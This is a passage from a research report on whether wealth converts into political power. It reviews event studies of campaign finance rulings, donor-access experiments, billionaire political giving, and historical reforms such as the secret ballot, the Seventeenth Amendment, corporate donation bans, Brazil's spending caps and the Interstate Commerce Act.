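Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda did this for about 450 of the Fortune 500 in *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions* (2004). They describe themselves as "good liberal Democrats" who had expected to find that donors profited handsomely. They looked first at thirteen dates between 1971 and 1976 when Congress, the courts and regulators were creating the modern PAC system. The shares of companies with PACs did about as well as those of other companies. Even Sun Oil's share price did not change significantly, though the company had asked for the 1975 ruling that let companies raise PAC money widely among their employees.

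The cleanest test of whether soft money bought favours came on 10 December 2003, when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on it by five votes to four. Soft money was the unlimited sums that companies could give to political parties, about $300 million in the 2000 elections, until Congress banned these gifts in 2002. The ruling surprised two of the researchers who later studied its effect on share prices. They had worked as consultants on opposite sides of the case, and both had thought the Court would probably strike down the ban. If soft money had been buying valuable favours, the big donors' shares should have fallen more than other companies' shares. The market fell about 0.5% that day. Shares in companies that had given little or no soft money fell 0.8%, and shares in the fifty companies that had given at least $1 million fell only 0.1%.

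These results are good evidence against enormous returns, but they provide little evidence about ordinary ones. The paper gives the example of a company with $5 billion in yearly profit that donates $1 million. If donations earned a hundred times their cost, losing the ability to donate would cut profit by 2%, and a fall of that size in donors' share prices would be easy to detect. If they earned ten times their cost, the loss would be 0.2% of profit, which is about the size of the random error in the soft-money test. The cycle of money and influence behind the gradual disempowerment argument can grow if a million dollars spent on politics brings in two million, a return too small to detect in share prices.

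A ban might leave share prices unchanged for other reasons. Investors may have expected companies to find another way to spend the money. Rival companies may also have been giving mainly to cancel out each other's gifts, in which case a ban would save them all money.

Share prices do respond to some political news. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda cite earlier event studies that found prices moved noticeably when Senator Henry Jackson died in 1983 and when Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party in 2001. Those events changed who held power in the Senate, whereas the campaign finance rulings changed only how companies could give. Investors seem to have cared more about who held office than about campaign finance rules.

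### Citizens United and the price of a connection

In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that companies could spend their own money on advertising for or against candidates, if they did so independently of the campaigns. *Citizens United vs. FEC and Corporate Political Activism* (Albuquerque, Lei and colleagues, 2019) studied how the ruling affected 1,722 listed companies. It counted each company's political connections, meaning directors, executives and senior managers who held or had held a government job. About two-thirds of the companies had at least one.

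Shares of companies with more connections did worse when the news came out. For a company of average size, the loss was about $6.9 million per connection. This is how much a connection's value fell, not its total value. The fall was probably because companies could now use advertising to buy some of the influence that had previously required a well-connected manager.

Companies' behavior after the ruling supports this. The ruling ended 23 states' bans on independent corporate spending in state elections. Afterwards, companies based in those states had 13.6% fewer connections to state government, relative to companies elsewhere. Their lobbying and PAC gifts did not change in the same way. Independent spending therefore replaced some connections, but not everything else that companies do to gain influence.

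Most of the loss came from connections below board level, such as senior vice-presidents, which suggests that former officials on the board were harder to replace with advertising. Companies in regulated industries gained value from the ruling overall, perhaps because they deal with the government so often that they benefit from another way to influence it.

Albuquerque et al. cite two studies that partly conflict with these findings. One found no market reaction among companies that lobbied or had PACs, and the other found that share prices fell at companies with large PAC gifts. The hiring evidence is more convincing than share prices alone because it shows companies acting on the change over several years. If substitution works in both directions, a new ban on independent spending would lead some companies to return to hiring former officials, and counting only the spending would overstate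 the ban's effect.

### Who gets a meeting

Kalla and Broockman avoided the problem of friendly donors by running an experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 members of the House, all from one party, who had not yet sponsored the bill, and asked each office for a meeting with about a dozen of the group's members who lived nearby. All of these people had given money to political campaigns, but the group revealed this to only a third of the offices, chosen at random, by describing the visitors as "local campaign donors". The other emails called them "local constituents".

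| Most senior person offered | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Being a donor had little effect on whether people got a meeting but a large effect on whom they met. Only 64 offices received the donor version, so 12.5% means eight offices, compared with three of the other 127. Still, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

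The emails did not say that the visitors had given to the member they wanted to see. The offices may have hoped for a future gift, or feared one to an opponent, which would fit the idea that money can influence politicians before anyone spends it. They may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the visitors cared more about politics than most people do.

The experiment measured access and provided little evidence about policy. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and the House never voted on it. In a summary of their work, Kalla and Broockman point out that their donors were ordinary people who weren't famous and hadn't given huge sums, and suggest that big donors must get access much more easily. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

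Donors do not seem to get special treatment everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent freedom-of-information requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. Money may matter less when officials have less choice. Public bodies have a legal duty to deal with such requests, while a congressman's chief of staff can meet whomever he likes.

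### Whose opinions become policy

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, studied whose opinions matched what the government did, without looking at donations. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy, then checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and recorded which powerful interest groups were for and against the change.

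Middle-income opinion predicts policy fairly well on its own, but its effect fell almost to zero when Gilens and Page put it into one model with affluent opinion and interest-group positions. A policy change that one in five affluent people favoured happened about 18% of the time, and one that four in five favoured happened about 45% of the time. The difference was similar for interest groups, from 16% for changes they strongly opposed to 47% for changes they strongly supported. The chance of a change stayed around 30% whether middle-income support was low or high.

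Critics reply that the two income groups mostly want the same things. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the policies, and that the rich won only 53% of the disagreements. According to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016), the groups split on the other 185 policies, with an average gap in support of only about 11 percentage points. With 185 cases, 53% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

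Gilens and Page accept that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but argue that this happens because affluent people want them too. The reason matters little while the two groups agree, but it would matter much more if AI left most people dependent on government payments and a few living on the profits, because the groups would then have more to disagree about.

It is less clear what the study shows about the very rich. The people it counts as affluent had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so many of them were probably doctors or married teachers. Gilens and Page defend using this group to represent the very rich by citing a 2011 survey in which the views of the top 2% of earners were much closer to those of the top 10% than to the average person's. In a blog exchange, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated"…?* (2026), the political scientist Peter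 Enns agrees that influence probably rises a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top, but says this is why a study of the first group cannot tell us about the second. National polls can't settle this because they seldom include even one billionaire.

### Very large fortunes

*Billionaires Are Swaying Elections in All Corners of America* (The New York Times, 2026) found that 300 billionaires and their close relatives gave 19% of all reported contributions in the 2024 federal elections, a figure that has been widely repeated. Together they gave more than $3 billion, or about $10 million per family. Before *Citizens United*, the billionaires' share was 0.3%. Reporters matched everyone on the *Forbes* billionaire lists from 2000 to 2025, along with their spouses, siblings and children, to federal donation records.

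The true figure may be higher, because the reporters left out gifts they could not verify and money that went through company PACs. The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* gives a lower figure because it counts fewer people and measures their giving against the total cost of elections. The 100 richest Americans covered about 0.25% of that cost in 2000 and 7.5% in 2024. Both analyses show a steep rise, which has continued since. The fifty billionaire families who gave the most had put more than $433 million into the 2026 midterms by 1 March, according to an advocacy group's count in Lake (2026), *Money usually wins elections*.

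This rise undermines part of the consumption explanation. In 2002 Ansolabehere and his co-authors argued that 20 million small donors protected the country from special interests, because candidates who needed more money turned to those donors. By 2024 a candidate could turn to a super PAC funded by a single billionaire. Super PACs are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI companies have since started using them too.

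Billionaires may still be consumers in the economists' sense. Jeff Yass, a co-founder of the trading firm Susquehanna, gave more than $100 million to federal campaigns in 2024, about 0.2% of his $59 billion fortune. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, says he gives about $50 million a year to political groups that support charter schools. A return on that money would not appear in any share price, because he is not trying to profit from it. But a person who changes how a state runs its schools has gained political power whether or not he profits, so this counts as conversion in this report's sense.

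The older studies are a poor guide to gifts of this size. Yass's federal giving in 2024 was more than 1,600 times the $60,000 difference associated with 2 points on the Chamber of Commerce scale. Extrapolating that far could overstate or understate the effect. Advertising has diminishing returns, and rich donors often oppose each other. In 2022 the hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin spent $50 million on a candidate for governor of Illinois who lost the Republican primary to a man backed by another billionaire. The winner then lost to J. B. Pritzker, a billionaire who had spent $152 million of his own money.

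However, a very large gift can help decide who holds office, and the best studies of votes exclude this effect by design. They compare each legislator only with himself in other years, which removes any effect that money had on his election. A donor who had put every member of a state's delegation into Congress would appear in such a study to have no influence. The excluded effect could be large, since a change of party moved the Chamber's score by more than 30 points.

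Nevada's 2022 governor's race shows how hard it is to measure what political money buys from a single case. The hotel owner Robert Bigelow gave about $12.3 million to committees that heavily backed Joe Lombardo, the Republican who narrowly won. Lombardo then vetoed limits on evictions, a subject on which Bigelow held strong views. Most Republican governors might have vetoed the same bills without such donations, but without Bigelow's money Nevada might have had a Democratic governor. The same question arises with McKinley in 1896, and it will remain hard to answer because so few elections have a single donor who gives this much.

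The best-measured returns in this literature are in access to officials and in employing people who have worked in government. The returns on PAC gifts to sitting members of Congress are small or too small to detect. Choosing who holds office could be worth far more than either, but its effects may take longer to appear than these studies allow. Event studies cover a few days, and Gilens and Page looked at four years. Yass supplied nearly 90% of the $14 million spent supporting the Republican who became Pennsylvania's attorney general in 2024. His political adviser, who was hoping for changes to the state's schools, noted that attorneys general often later become governor.

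## Before-and-after studies of election reforms

Between 1888 and 1913 Americans changed how they voted, how parties picked candidates, who chose senators and who could pay for campaigns. Researchers can use these reforms to study how money affects who holds office, an effect that the best studies of votes in Congress leave out. Simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead because other things changed too. In 1913 alone the country got directly elected senators, an income tax and a Democratic president. The stronger studies compare the change in places that adopted a reform with the change in places that didn't. If turnout falls ten points in states with a new kind of ballot and three points in the others, the ballot probably accounts for about seven points of the drop.

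### The secret ballot

Before 1888, American parties printed their own ballots, often on coloured paper, and voters put them in the box in front of onlookers. Anyone who had paid for a vote could therefore check how the voter cast it. Under the secret or "Australian" ballot, the government printed one ballot listing every candidate, and each voter marked it in private. Most states adopted this system within eight years of Massachusetts doing so.

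The economist Jac Heckelman compared elections for governor before and after states adopted the secret ballot, and estimated that it cut turnout by about 7 percentage points. He thinks turnout fell because many men had voted only for pay, and buyers stopped paying once they could not check how the men voted. If so, the fall in turnout is a sign that the reform reduced vote buying.

But some of those missing voters probably couldn't read. In 1890 more than half of Black Americans were illiterate, compared with about 8% of white Americans. A man who couldn't read could still recognise a party's ballot by its colour, but the new ballot listed dozens of names. Southern Democrats understood this, and in Arkansas one of their campaign songs praised the new ballot for defeating Black voters. Heckelman's 7 points therefore include both men who stopped voting because nobody bribed them and men who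 couldn't read the new ballot, and turnout figures alone cannot separate the two groups.

Vote buyers also adapted. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser read newspaper reports of election corruption in rural New York and found that, after the reform, more of the reports described party workers paying the other side's supporters to stay home. A buyer could no longer see how a man voted, but could still see whether he went to the polls. *The 100th Anniversary of the 17th Amendment* (Schiller and Stewart, 2013) recounts how a political operative in Nevada advised Francis Newlands, who had married into a banking fortune. The operative recommended free drinks, payments to newspaper editors and gifts to other candidates on the ticket. Newlands won a seat in the House in 1892.

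The clearest evidence that a secret ballot can weaken the rich comes from Chile, which introduced an official ballot in 1958. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that right-wing parties had done better in districts where many labourers lived on large estates and depended on the landowner. After 1958 that advantage disappeared. Land prices in those districts also fell, so buyers had apparently been paying partly for control over the labourers' votes.

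Montana adopted the secret ballot in 1889, according to a timeline from the Montana Historical Society. But its legislators still chose the state's US senators by open vote, so anyone who bribed a legislator could see whether he voted as agreed.

### What a Senate seat cost

Until 1913, state legislatures elected US senators. Under an 1866 federal law, a legislature's two chambers first voted separately. If they did not agree on a candidate, they met together and voted at least once a day until someone had a majority or the session ended. A deadlock could last for weeks, and the bribe needed to buy a legislator's vote could rise every day.

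William Clark, a Montana copper-mine owner, won a seat this way in January 1899 after 18 days of voting. The Verdigris Project's *Butte, America's Story Episode 290*, a local history series, says the price of a vote rose from a few hundred dollars to $10,000, and reached $30,000 for one state senator. It says Clark paid $431,000 in bribes and offered another $200,000 that was refused. Schiller and Stewart report that Clark and his main rival together spent over $1 million, or $27.8 million in 2012 dollars.

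A Senate committee found that Clark was not entitled to the seat, and he resigned in May 1900 before the full Senate could vote. His allies had meanwhile got Montana's governor out of the state, and the lieutenant governor appointed Clark to the seat he had just vacated. The governor came back and cancelled the appointment. Exposure kept Clark out of the Senate for about ten months, until a new legislature elected him again in 1901 and he served a full term.

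Most seats surely cost much less. Schiller and Stewart collected the recorded votes from 752 Senate elections between 1871 and 1913, but they give prices for only three. Besides Montana, these are the 1897 Oregon election, in which candidates spent a combined $305,000, and Newlands's election, which he estimated cost him $55,000. Schiller and Stewart average the three and multiply by 17 elections a year to get an annual total of about $215 million in 2012 dollars. That is probably far too high, since they picked Montana and Oregon as notable cases. If every seat had cost what Newlands estimated for his, the annual total would have been about $25 million.

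Their voting records are much better evidence than their prices, and the records suggest a limit on what bribery could do. The party that controlled the legislature won 98% of the elections, and men who had already held elected office won more than 80%. A rich man could buy his way past rivals in his own party, but he could rarely buy a seat from a legislature that the other party controlled. To change which party controlled it, he had to spend money on the legislators' own campaigns.

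### What direct election changed

The House first passed a constitutional amendment for direct election in January 1893. It passed similar ones in four of the next five Congresses, but the Senate, whose members owed their seats to the existing system, blocked them all (Carson, Madonna and colleagues 2012, *Building a Record*). The Senate finally agreed in 1911, and the states ratified the Seventeenth Amendment in April 1913. Some southern senators resisted to the end because the final version let Congress oversee Senate elections, which they feared would threaten white rule. Ratification came twenty years after the first House vote, even though the reform was popular and Clark's case had given its supporters a strong example.

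Schiller and Stewart think the Seventeenth Amendment failed. It was supposed to reduce the influence of rich people and money in Senate elections, but in 2012 Senate candidates raised and spent $1.168 billion. Senators have also become harder to remove. Legislatures re-elected 70% of the incumbents who sought another term, while voters in 2012 re-elected 91%.

The comparison of spending is weaker than it looks. The 2012 total covers a two-year election cycle, so it comes to about $584 million a year. That is less than three times Schiller and Stewart's estimate for the earlier period, while the American economy was about thirty times as large in 2012 as in 1900. By their figures, therefore, Senate seats took a much larger share of national income before the amendment. Even if every seat had cost only what Newlands paid, the shares would be roughly equal. A century of other changes, including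 television, also separates the two periods.

Gailmard and Jenkins (2006), in *Agency Problems and Electoral Institutions*, reach a more favourable verdict. They placed each senator on a left-right scale according to his votes, and used the Democratic share of his state's presidential vote to measure what its people wanted. Before the amendment, a senator from a slightly Republican state and one from a slightly Democratic state tended to vote almost as differently as senators from solidly Republican and solidly Democratic states. Afterwards, senators from politically middling states were more likely to have moderate voting records.

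But two senators from the same state also began to vote less alike. Gailmard and Jenkins attribute both results to the change in who monitored senators. State legislators knew a lot about politics and could watch a senator closely, but they held him to their own wishes. Once voters took over, the standard was closer to what voters wanted, but senators were watched less carefully. The published version, Gailmard and Jenkins (2009), *Agency Problems, the 17th Amendment, and Representation in the Senate*, adds that nothing similar happened in the House, where election rules had not changed, which makes it less likely that a national trend caused the shift in the Senate.

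Both verdicts can be right, because a senator can vote with his state on the large questions that make up a left-right score and still do favours for a donor on a clause few voters will hear about. Looser monitoring may make this easier. Gailmard and Jenkins can't tell whether senators used their new freedom to follow their own beliefs or to please interest groups. The one finding about policy is second-hand. *Understanding the Constitution*, from the Independence Institute, an advocacy group, cites research in which senators were no more likely to support Progressive laws after 1913 than before.

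Another problem is that many senators already answered to voters before the amendment. By 1912, 29 or 30 states held primaries for the Senate, in which party members voted for the candidate they wanted the legislature to choose. Under the Oregon system, which began with a 1901 law, state officials sent the popular vote to the legislature, and legislators who ignored it risked their own seats. Gailmard and Jenkins count senators chosen in these ways in the "before" group, so their estimate is probably too small, and much of the credit for making senators answer to voters belongs to the states.

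*The direct election of senators and the emergence of the modern presidency*, by Gray, Jenkins and Potter, uses the uneven timing to compare senators from states with and without Senate primaries. It covers 32 votes, from 1877 onwards, on whether to give the president more freedom over tariffs and treaties. Twenty-six senators voted under both systems, and they were about 25 percentage points more likely to side with the president once they had to face voters. The estimate is rough because there were so few of these senators, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 47 points. The House again showed no such change.

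This is the best evidence that direct election changed what senators did, though reformers had not asked for this change. Party bosses and rich patrons had wanted senators who would defend the Senate's powers over trade and treaties. Direct election weakened the patrons. Ordinary voters cared less about foreign policy, so senators defended those powers less firmly, which weakened a check on the president.

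### Primaries and the citizen initiative

Reformers introduced direct primaries to take nominations away from party conventions, where bosses and railroad lawyers could make deals. Most states adopted them in the first two decades of the twentieth century. Shigeo Hirano, James Snyder and co-authors have assembled the best data on these primaries. They found that primaries were often competitive at first, especially where one party dominated, but became less so over later decades. They also found little evidence that adopting primaries changed how far apart the parties voted in Congress. No study of similar quality has tested whether primaries made nominees less dependent on companies.

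Candidates now had to pay for two campaigns. In 1918 the car manufacturer Henry Ford ran for the Senate in both parties' Michigan primaries. He lost the Republican primary to another rich industrialist, Truman Newberry, who then beat him in the general election. *Senator Condemned for Excessive Campaign Expenditures*, a Senate history page, calls their contest one of the costliest of the era.

Pennsylvania's 1926 Republican primary was even more expensive. Candidates for governor and senator ran in pairs. According to the U.S. Senate's *The Election Case of William B. Wilson v. William S. Vare*, a committee found that supporters of Senator George Pepper and his running mate spent $1.8 million, including $75,000 from Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon and his family. William Vare, the boss of Philadelphia's Republican organisation, spent about $785,000 with his running mate and still beat Pepper.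 The most expensive campaign lost, which rarely happens when candidates bribe legislators individually.

The Senate refused to seat Vare because of the spending and of fraud in the general election, but it took until December 1929 to decide. Pennsylvania's governor then appointed Joseph Grundy to the seat, a textile manufacturer who had given heavily to the governor's campaign.

In Illinois, the electricity magnate Samuel Insull gave $125,000 to the 1926 primary campaign of Frank Smith, who chaired the state commission that regulated Insull's companies. The U.S. Senate's *The Election Case of Frank L. Smith of Illinois (1928)* records that the Senate refused to seat Smith too, by 61 votes to 23. Direct election had ended the bribery of legislators for Senate seats, but very rich men could still pay for the candidates.

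In the South, the primary helped shut Black people out of politics. Democrats won nearly every general election there, so the Democratic primary decided who held office, and the party let only white people vote in it. Texas put the exclusion into law in 1923. The Supreme Court did not end white primaries until 1944.

California added the citizen initiative in 1911, largely to get around a legislature that the Southern Pacific Railroad had influenced for decades. If enough people sign a petition for a law, voters decide on it directly. The economist John Matsusaka compared states with and without the initiative. From 1960 to 1990, governments in initiative states spent about 4% less than those elsewhere, but in the first half of the twentieth century they spent more. He concludes that the initiative moves policy towards whatever most voters want at the time. That would be a gain for voters,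 but taxes and spending are only part of what companies care about.

Companies can use initiatives too. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups were good at defeating measures they disliked but had trouble passing their own, because it is easier to buy advertising than to win a majority. But in 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a California initiative that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, and it won with 59% of the vote. A majority can also use the initiative against a minority, as Oklahoma's voters did in 1910 when they imposed a literacy test that exempted most white men. The Supreme Court struck the test down five years later.

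Turnout in presidential elections fell from about 79% of eligible voters in 1896 to 59% in 1912. The secret ballot explains part of the drop, but poll taxes, new registration rules and the lack of party competition in much of the country also contributed. Many of those who stopped voting were poor, and the poor had the most to gain from limits on the political power of wealth.

### The ban on corporate gifts

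The Tillman Act of 1907 was the first federal law on campaign money. A senator from New Hampshire had proposed a similar ban several years earlier but found no support until the insurance companies' gifts became public in 1905. The law left three large gaps.

The law at first covered only gifts of money. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, its definition of a gift later expanded to include anything of value, but companies continued to lend members of Congress office space and typewriters and pay for their travel. Some kept people on the payroll who worked only on a congressman's campaign.

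No agency enforced the ban, and a company that broke it faced a fine of at most $5,000, a tenth of what New York Life had given in 1904. The ban also did not apply to the people who owned and ran companies. Mellon could give as much of his own money as he liked in 1926, and a company could raise an executive's pay to cover his donations.

Congress's first disclosure law, passed in 1910, required reports of spending only in general elections, because the Senate had removed provisions on primaries and on reporting before the election. Congress restored both provisions in 1911 and limited spending to $5,000 for House candidates and $10,000 for Senate candidates. Carson and co-authors note that the limits came from an amendment Senator James Reed wrote hurriedly as debate was ending.

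A jury convicted Newberry of exceeding the limits in Michigan, but in 1921 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction and ruled that Congress had no power over primaries. Congress therefore left primaries out of the Federal Corrupt Practices Act of 1925. This exempted the most important election in a Republican state like Pennsylvania. The law also limited only what candidates themselves spent, so supporters could set up committees that spent as much as they wanted. It stayed in force until the early 1970s, but prosecutors almost never used it.

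No one can say how much the 1907 ban reduced corporate giving. Companies did not have to report gifts until after the ban, so a before-and-after study lacks the earlier figures it needs. We know only that the ban was easy to evade and that companies and their owners evaded it.

### Buckley, Citizens United and Montana

After the Watergate scandal, Congress tried again, limiting both donations and spending and creating an agency to enforce the limits. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court kept the limits on donations but struck down those on spending. It ruled that only preventing corruption, or the appearance of it, could justify restricting political speech. *The Concept of Corruption In Campaign Finance Law* lists aims the Court rejected as justifications for such restrictions, including making citizens' influence more equal and elections more competitive. Most of what this report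 calls conversion involves no bribe, so under *Buckley* Congress can do little about it by limiting spending.

Companies still could not spend their own funds on federal elections. Congress had instead let them take part through PACs funded by voluntary gifts from stockholders (Macey and Strine 2020). Unlike New York Life's policyholders, other stockholders did not have to pay for politics they disagreed with. *Citizens United* ended the restriction on independent spending in 2010, but the core of the 1907 law, its ban on direct corporate gifts to federal candidates, remains in force.

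The ruling also gave researchers a better test than the original reforms had, because it ended bans on independent corporate spending in 23 states at once, while the other states had no such bans. Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams found that Republican candidates' chances of winning seats in the affected state legislatures rose by about 4 percentage points. Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines found that after 2010 the affected states adopted laws more favourable to companies than one would have expected from the other states, with no such shift on issues in which companies had little stake.

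This is stronger evidence than the share prices in earlier studies of the ruling, because it measures what governments did. It also suggests that the old state bans did some good despite their loopholes. One reason for caution is that Republicans won many state legislatures in 2010 regardless of the ruling. Comparing states that had bans with states that didn't accounts for this only if Republican gains would otherwise have been about equally large in both groups.

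The laws that fell included Montana's ban on corporate election spending, which voters had passed by initiative in 1912, when Clark's bribes were a recent memory. The Supreme Court used *Citizens United* to strike it down a century later, according to the Flathead Beacon's *The Montana Plan Appears Set to Qualify for November's Ballot* (2026). In November 2026 about 65% of voters approved a replacement, Initiative 194, according to Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026). Donald Trump had won the state by nearly 20 points two years earlier, so many Republicans must have supported the measure.

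The new law instead relies on the state's authority to charter companies and grant them powers. Under the plan, Montana would revoke all the powers it has granted companies, then grant back only those needed to do business, leaving out the power to spend on politics (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). The law also applies to companies from other states and to the non-profits that pass on money from undisclosed donors. Common Dreams reports that a violator would lose its privileges to do business in Montana, which most companies would fear far more than a $5,000 fine.

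*Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that critics expect the Supreme Court to reject the initiative. But an expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* thinks that even the current justices would hesitate to turn corporate law into a First Amendment matter. If the law survives, it will still have the same gap as the Tillman Act. It restricts "artificial persons", so a billionaire could still spend his own money.

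### Brazil's spending limits

Brazil provided a cleaner test of spending limits than any American reform. In 2015, during a huge corruption scandal involving construction companies and the state oil company, its Supreme Court banned corporate donations and its Congress capped campaign spending. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) studied how the caps affected the 2016 mayoral elections.

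The cap depended on the most that any candidate in the town had spent in 2012. If 70% of that amount was below R$100,000 (about $30,000), the cap was R$100,000. Otherwise, it was 70% of that amount. Towns just above and below that threshold would have had nearly the same cap, but officials then adjusted the two kinds of cap for inflation over different periods, raising the flat cap by 8% and the other by about 34%. As a result, a town just below the threshold had a cap of about R$108,000, and one just above it had a cap of about R$134,000. Towns so close to the threshold should have differed little in other ways, so any sudden difference in their elections was probably due to the cap.

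Avis and co-authors estimate that a cap 25% lower brought these changes:

- The number of candidates rose by 9%.
- The average candidate was 40% less wealthy.
- The re-election rate fell by 11 percentage points.

The winners were also less wealthy and spent less of their own money. A cap hurts sitting mayors most because they can raise money more easily. It also encourages new people to run. In the study's model, halving a cap of R$100,000 lowers the average incumbent's vote share by 6 percentage points, and about half of that drop comes from the new candidates.

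Unlike the American laws, Brazil's law required candidates to report every transaction within 72 hours and punished anyone who exceeded the cap with a fine of five to ten times the excess and a possible eight-year ban from office. Brazil has no PACs, and it gives candidates free time on television and radio. Rich supporters therefore had fewer legal ways around the cap than Mellon did in Pennsylvania.

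However, in the version published in 2022, Avis and colleagues found no significant short-run improvement in outcomes such as education and health under mayors elected with stricter caps. Donors may still have got fewer favours, since a mayor can stop steering contracts to his backers without test scores rising within one term. The study also can't measure the effect of the ban on corporate donations, because the ban began everywhere at the same time.

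Evidence from Colombia shows the favours more directly. Donation limits in Colombia vary with the size of the electorate. Mayors elected under looser limits gave their donors more public contracts, and the donors' contracts went over budget more often.

In French local elections, candidates in districts of more than 9,000 people face a spending cap and can get part of their costs back from the state. *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes* found that these rules made races more competitive and incumbents less likely to win again, but had no effect on how representative the winners were. The refunds seemed to matter more than the cap. They are also more useful to Americans, because *Buckley* rules out a compulsory cap like Brazil's but allows governments to pay for campaigns and to ask candidates who take the money to accept a limit.

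## The record of regulation, antitrust and taxation

Election reforms limited how rich people could use their money in politics. Between 1887 and 1916 Congress also passed laws aimed at the fortunes themselves, regulating railroad rates, outlawing monopolies, and taxing large incomes and estates. If these laws had made the fortunes much smaller, their owners would have had less to spend on politics under any election rules. But most of the laws took a long time to have any effect, partly because the Supreme Court weakened or struck down three of them between January 1895 and November 1897.

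### Why so many people wanted railroad regulation

A railroad spends most of its money on track, stations and engines before it carries anything, and carrying one more carload then costs very little. Where several railroads connected the same two cities, each could gain by cutting its rates to win business from the others, but when they all did, none earned enough to pay for its track. The railroads tried to stop these rate wars by forming pools, in which competing lines shared revenue by a formula. But they could not enforce the agreements in court, and members cheated by giving some customers secret discounts.

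Many small towns had only one railroad, which could charge them much more. For example, sending goods from San Francisco to Salt Lake City could cost twice as much as sending them all the way to New York, apparently even as late as 1905 (Langlois 2016, *Antitrust*).

Nearly everyone had a complaint, but their complaints conflicted. Towns served by only one railroad wanted lower rates for short journeys. Western farmers who shipped their crops a long way benefited from the rate wars and opposed pools. Independent oil companies wanted to end Standard Oil's rebates. The railroads wanted the government to make pools legal and enforce them.

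### Did the railroads get the law they wanted?

In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 was a victory for the railroads. He thought they wanted a federal law to escape state legislatures that listened to farmers, and to end the rate wars that pools had failed to stop. If he was right, the first big federal countermeasure of the period was itself a case of wealth converting into political power.

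The Mises Institute's *Regulating the Railroads*, a libertarian account that follows Kolko, collects the evidence for this view. Albert Fink, who ran the most successful pools, wrote in 1876 that the railroads might need government authority to make them cooperate. In 1884 a vice-president of the Pennsylvania Railroad told a House committee that most railroads would be delighted with a commission that set rates high enough to guarantee them 6% dividends. Dozens of railroad men testified to a Senate committee the next year, and all but one supported federal regulation in principle.

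The first commissioners were also friendly to the railroads. The chairman, Thomas Cooley, had worked as an arbitrator for one of Fink's pools. Another commissioner, Aldace Walker, left after two years to run an association through which railroads agreed on their rates. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney, who became US attorney general a few months later, advised a railroad president not to try to get the commission abolished. Olney thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

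The main problem for Kolko's argument is that the Act banned pools, which were what the railroads had wanted most. Two bills had reached the final negotiations. Senator Shelby Cullom's created a commission and left room for pools. John Reagan, a Texas Democrat in the House who had worked with Pennsylvania's oil producers, wanted to ban pools and have the courts rather than a commission enforce the law. His bill also stopped railroads from charging more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line. Reagan accepted the commission but refused to give up the ban on pools, and the short-haul rule survived in a weaker form. Langlois observes that the Act banned pools even though it created a commission suited to managing them.

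Shippers lobbied hard for these measures. More than 2,000 oil producers and Pittsburgh businessmen signed petitions for a bill against rebates in 1876, and a similar bill in 1878 drew nearly 15,000 signatures. But a railroad's lawyer apparently drafted the 1876 bill. Many railroads were tired of paying rebates to Standard Oil and were glad to have a law that let them stop.

The votes in Congress also fit a compromise better than a railroad victory. Poole and Rosenthal (1994), in *Congress and Railroad Regulation*, studied the important votes on railroad regulation from 1874 to 1887. They used each member's whole voting record to place him on two dimensions, roughly left to right and rural to urban. By the mid-1880s, these positions predicted votes on railroads well. In January 1885, for example, they predicted all but 28 of the 218 members' votes on whether to remove the short-haul rule from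 Reagan's House bill. Measures of what each district stood to gain or lose added little.

Reagan's supporters were mostly southern Democrats and members from farming areas, many of whom also wanted cheaper money. His opponents were mostly Republicans, the party closest to the railroads. The Senate divided similarly in May 1886 over a short-haul amendment from Johnson Camden, the Standard Oil ally whom Tarbell accused of helping to stop the first bill. Democrats backed it by 24 to 2 and Republicans opposed it by 22 to 5. The railroads' usual allies would hardly have fought so much of the law if it had been just what the railroads wanted, though the votes don't show who persuaded a committee to soften a clause. Each side was also stronger in a different chamber, which *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* treats as one of the main reasons the law took the form it did.

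Opponents had other ways to delay the bill. In 1884 House Republicans nearly defeated it with an amendment against racial discrimination on trains, which split the bill's supporters but did not affect rates.

### What investors expected from the Act

Share prices offer another test of who gained. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, ran an event study of six groups of shares around two events. Five groups were railroads from different regions, and the sixth was coal-mining companies, which shipped mostly over short distances. The first event was the Supreme Court's *Wabash* ruling in October 1886, which stopped states from regulating rates on interstate journeys and so made a federal law more likely. The second was the start of the new commission's work in the spring of 1887. Across both events, the coal companies' shares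 rose about 16% more than expected, and the railroad groups' shares rose between 2% and 13% more than expected.

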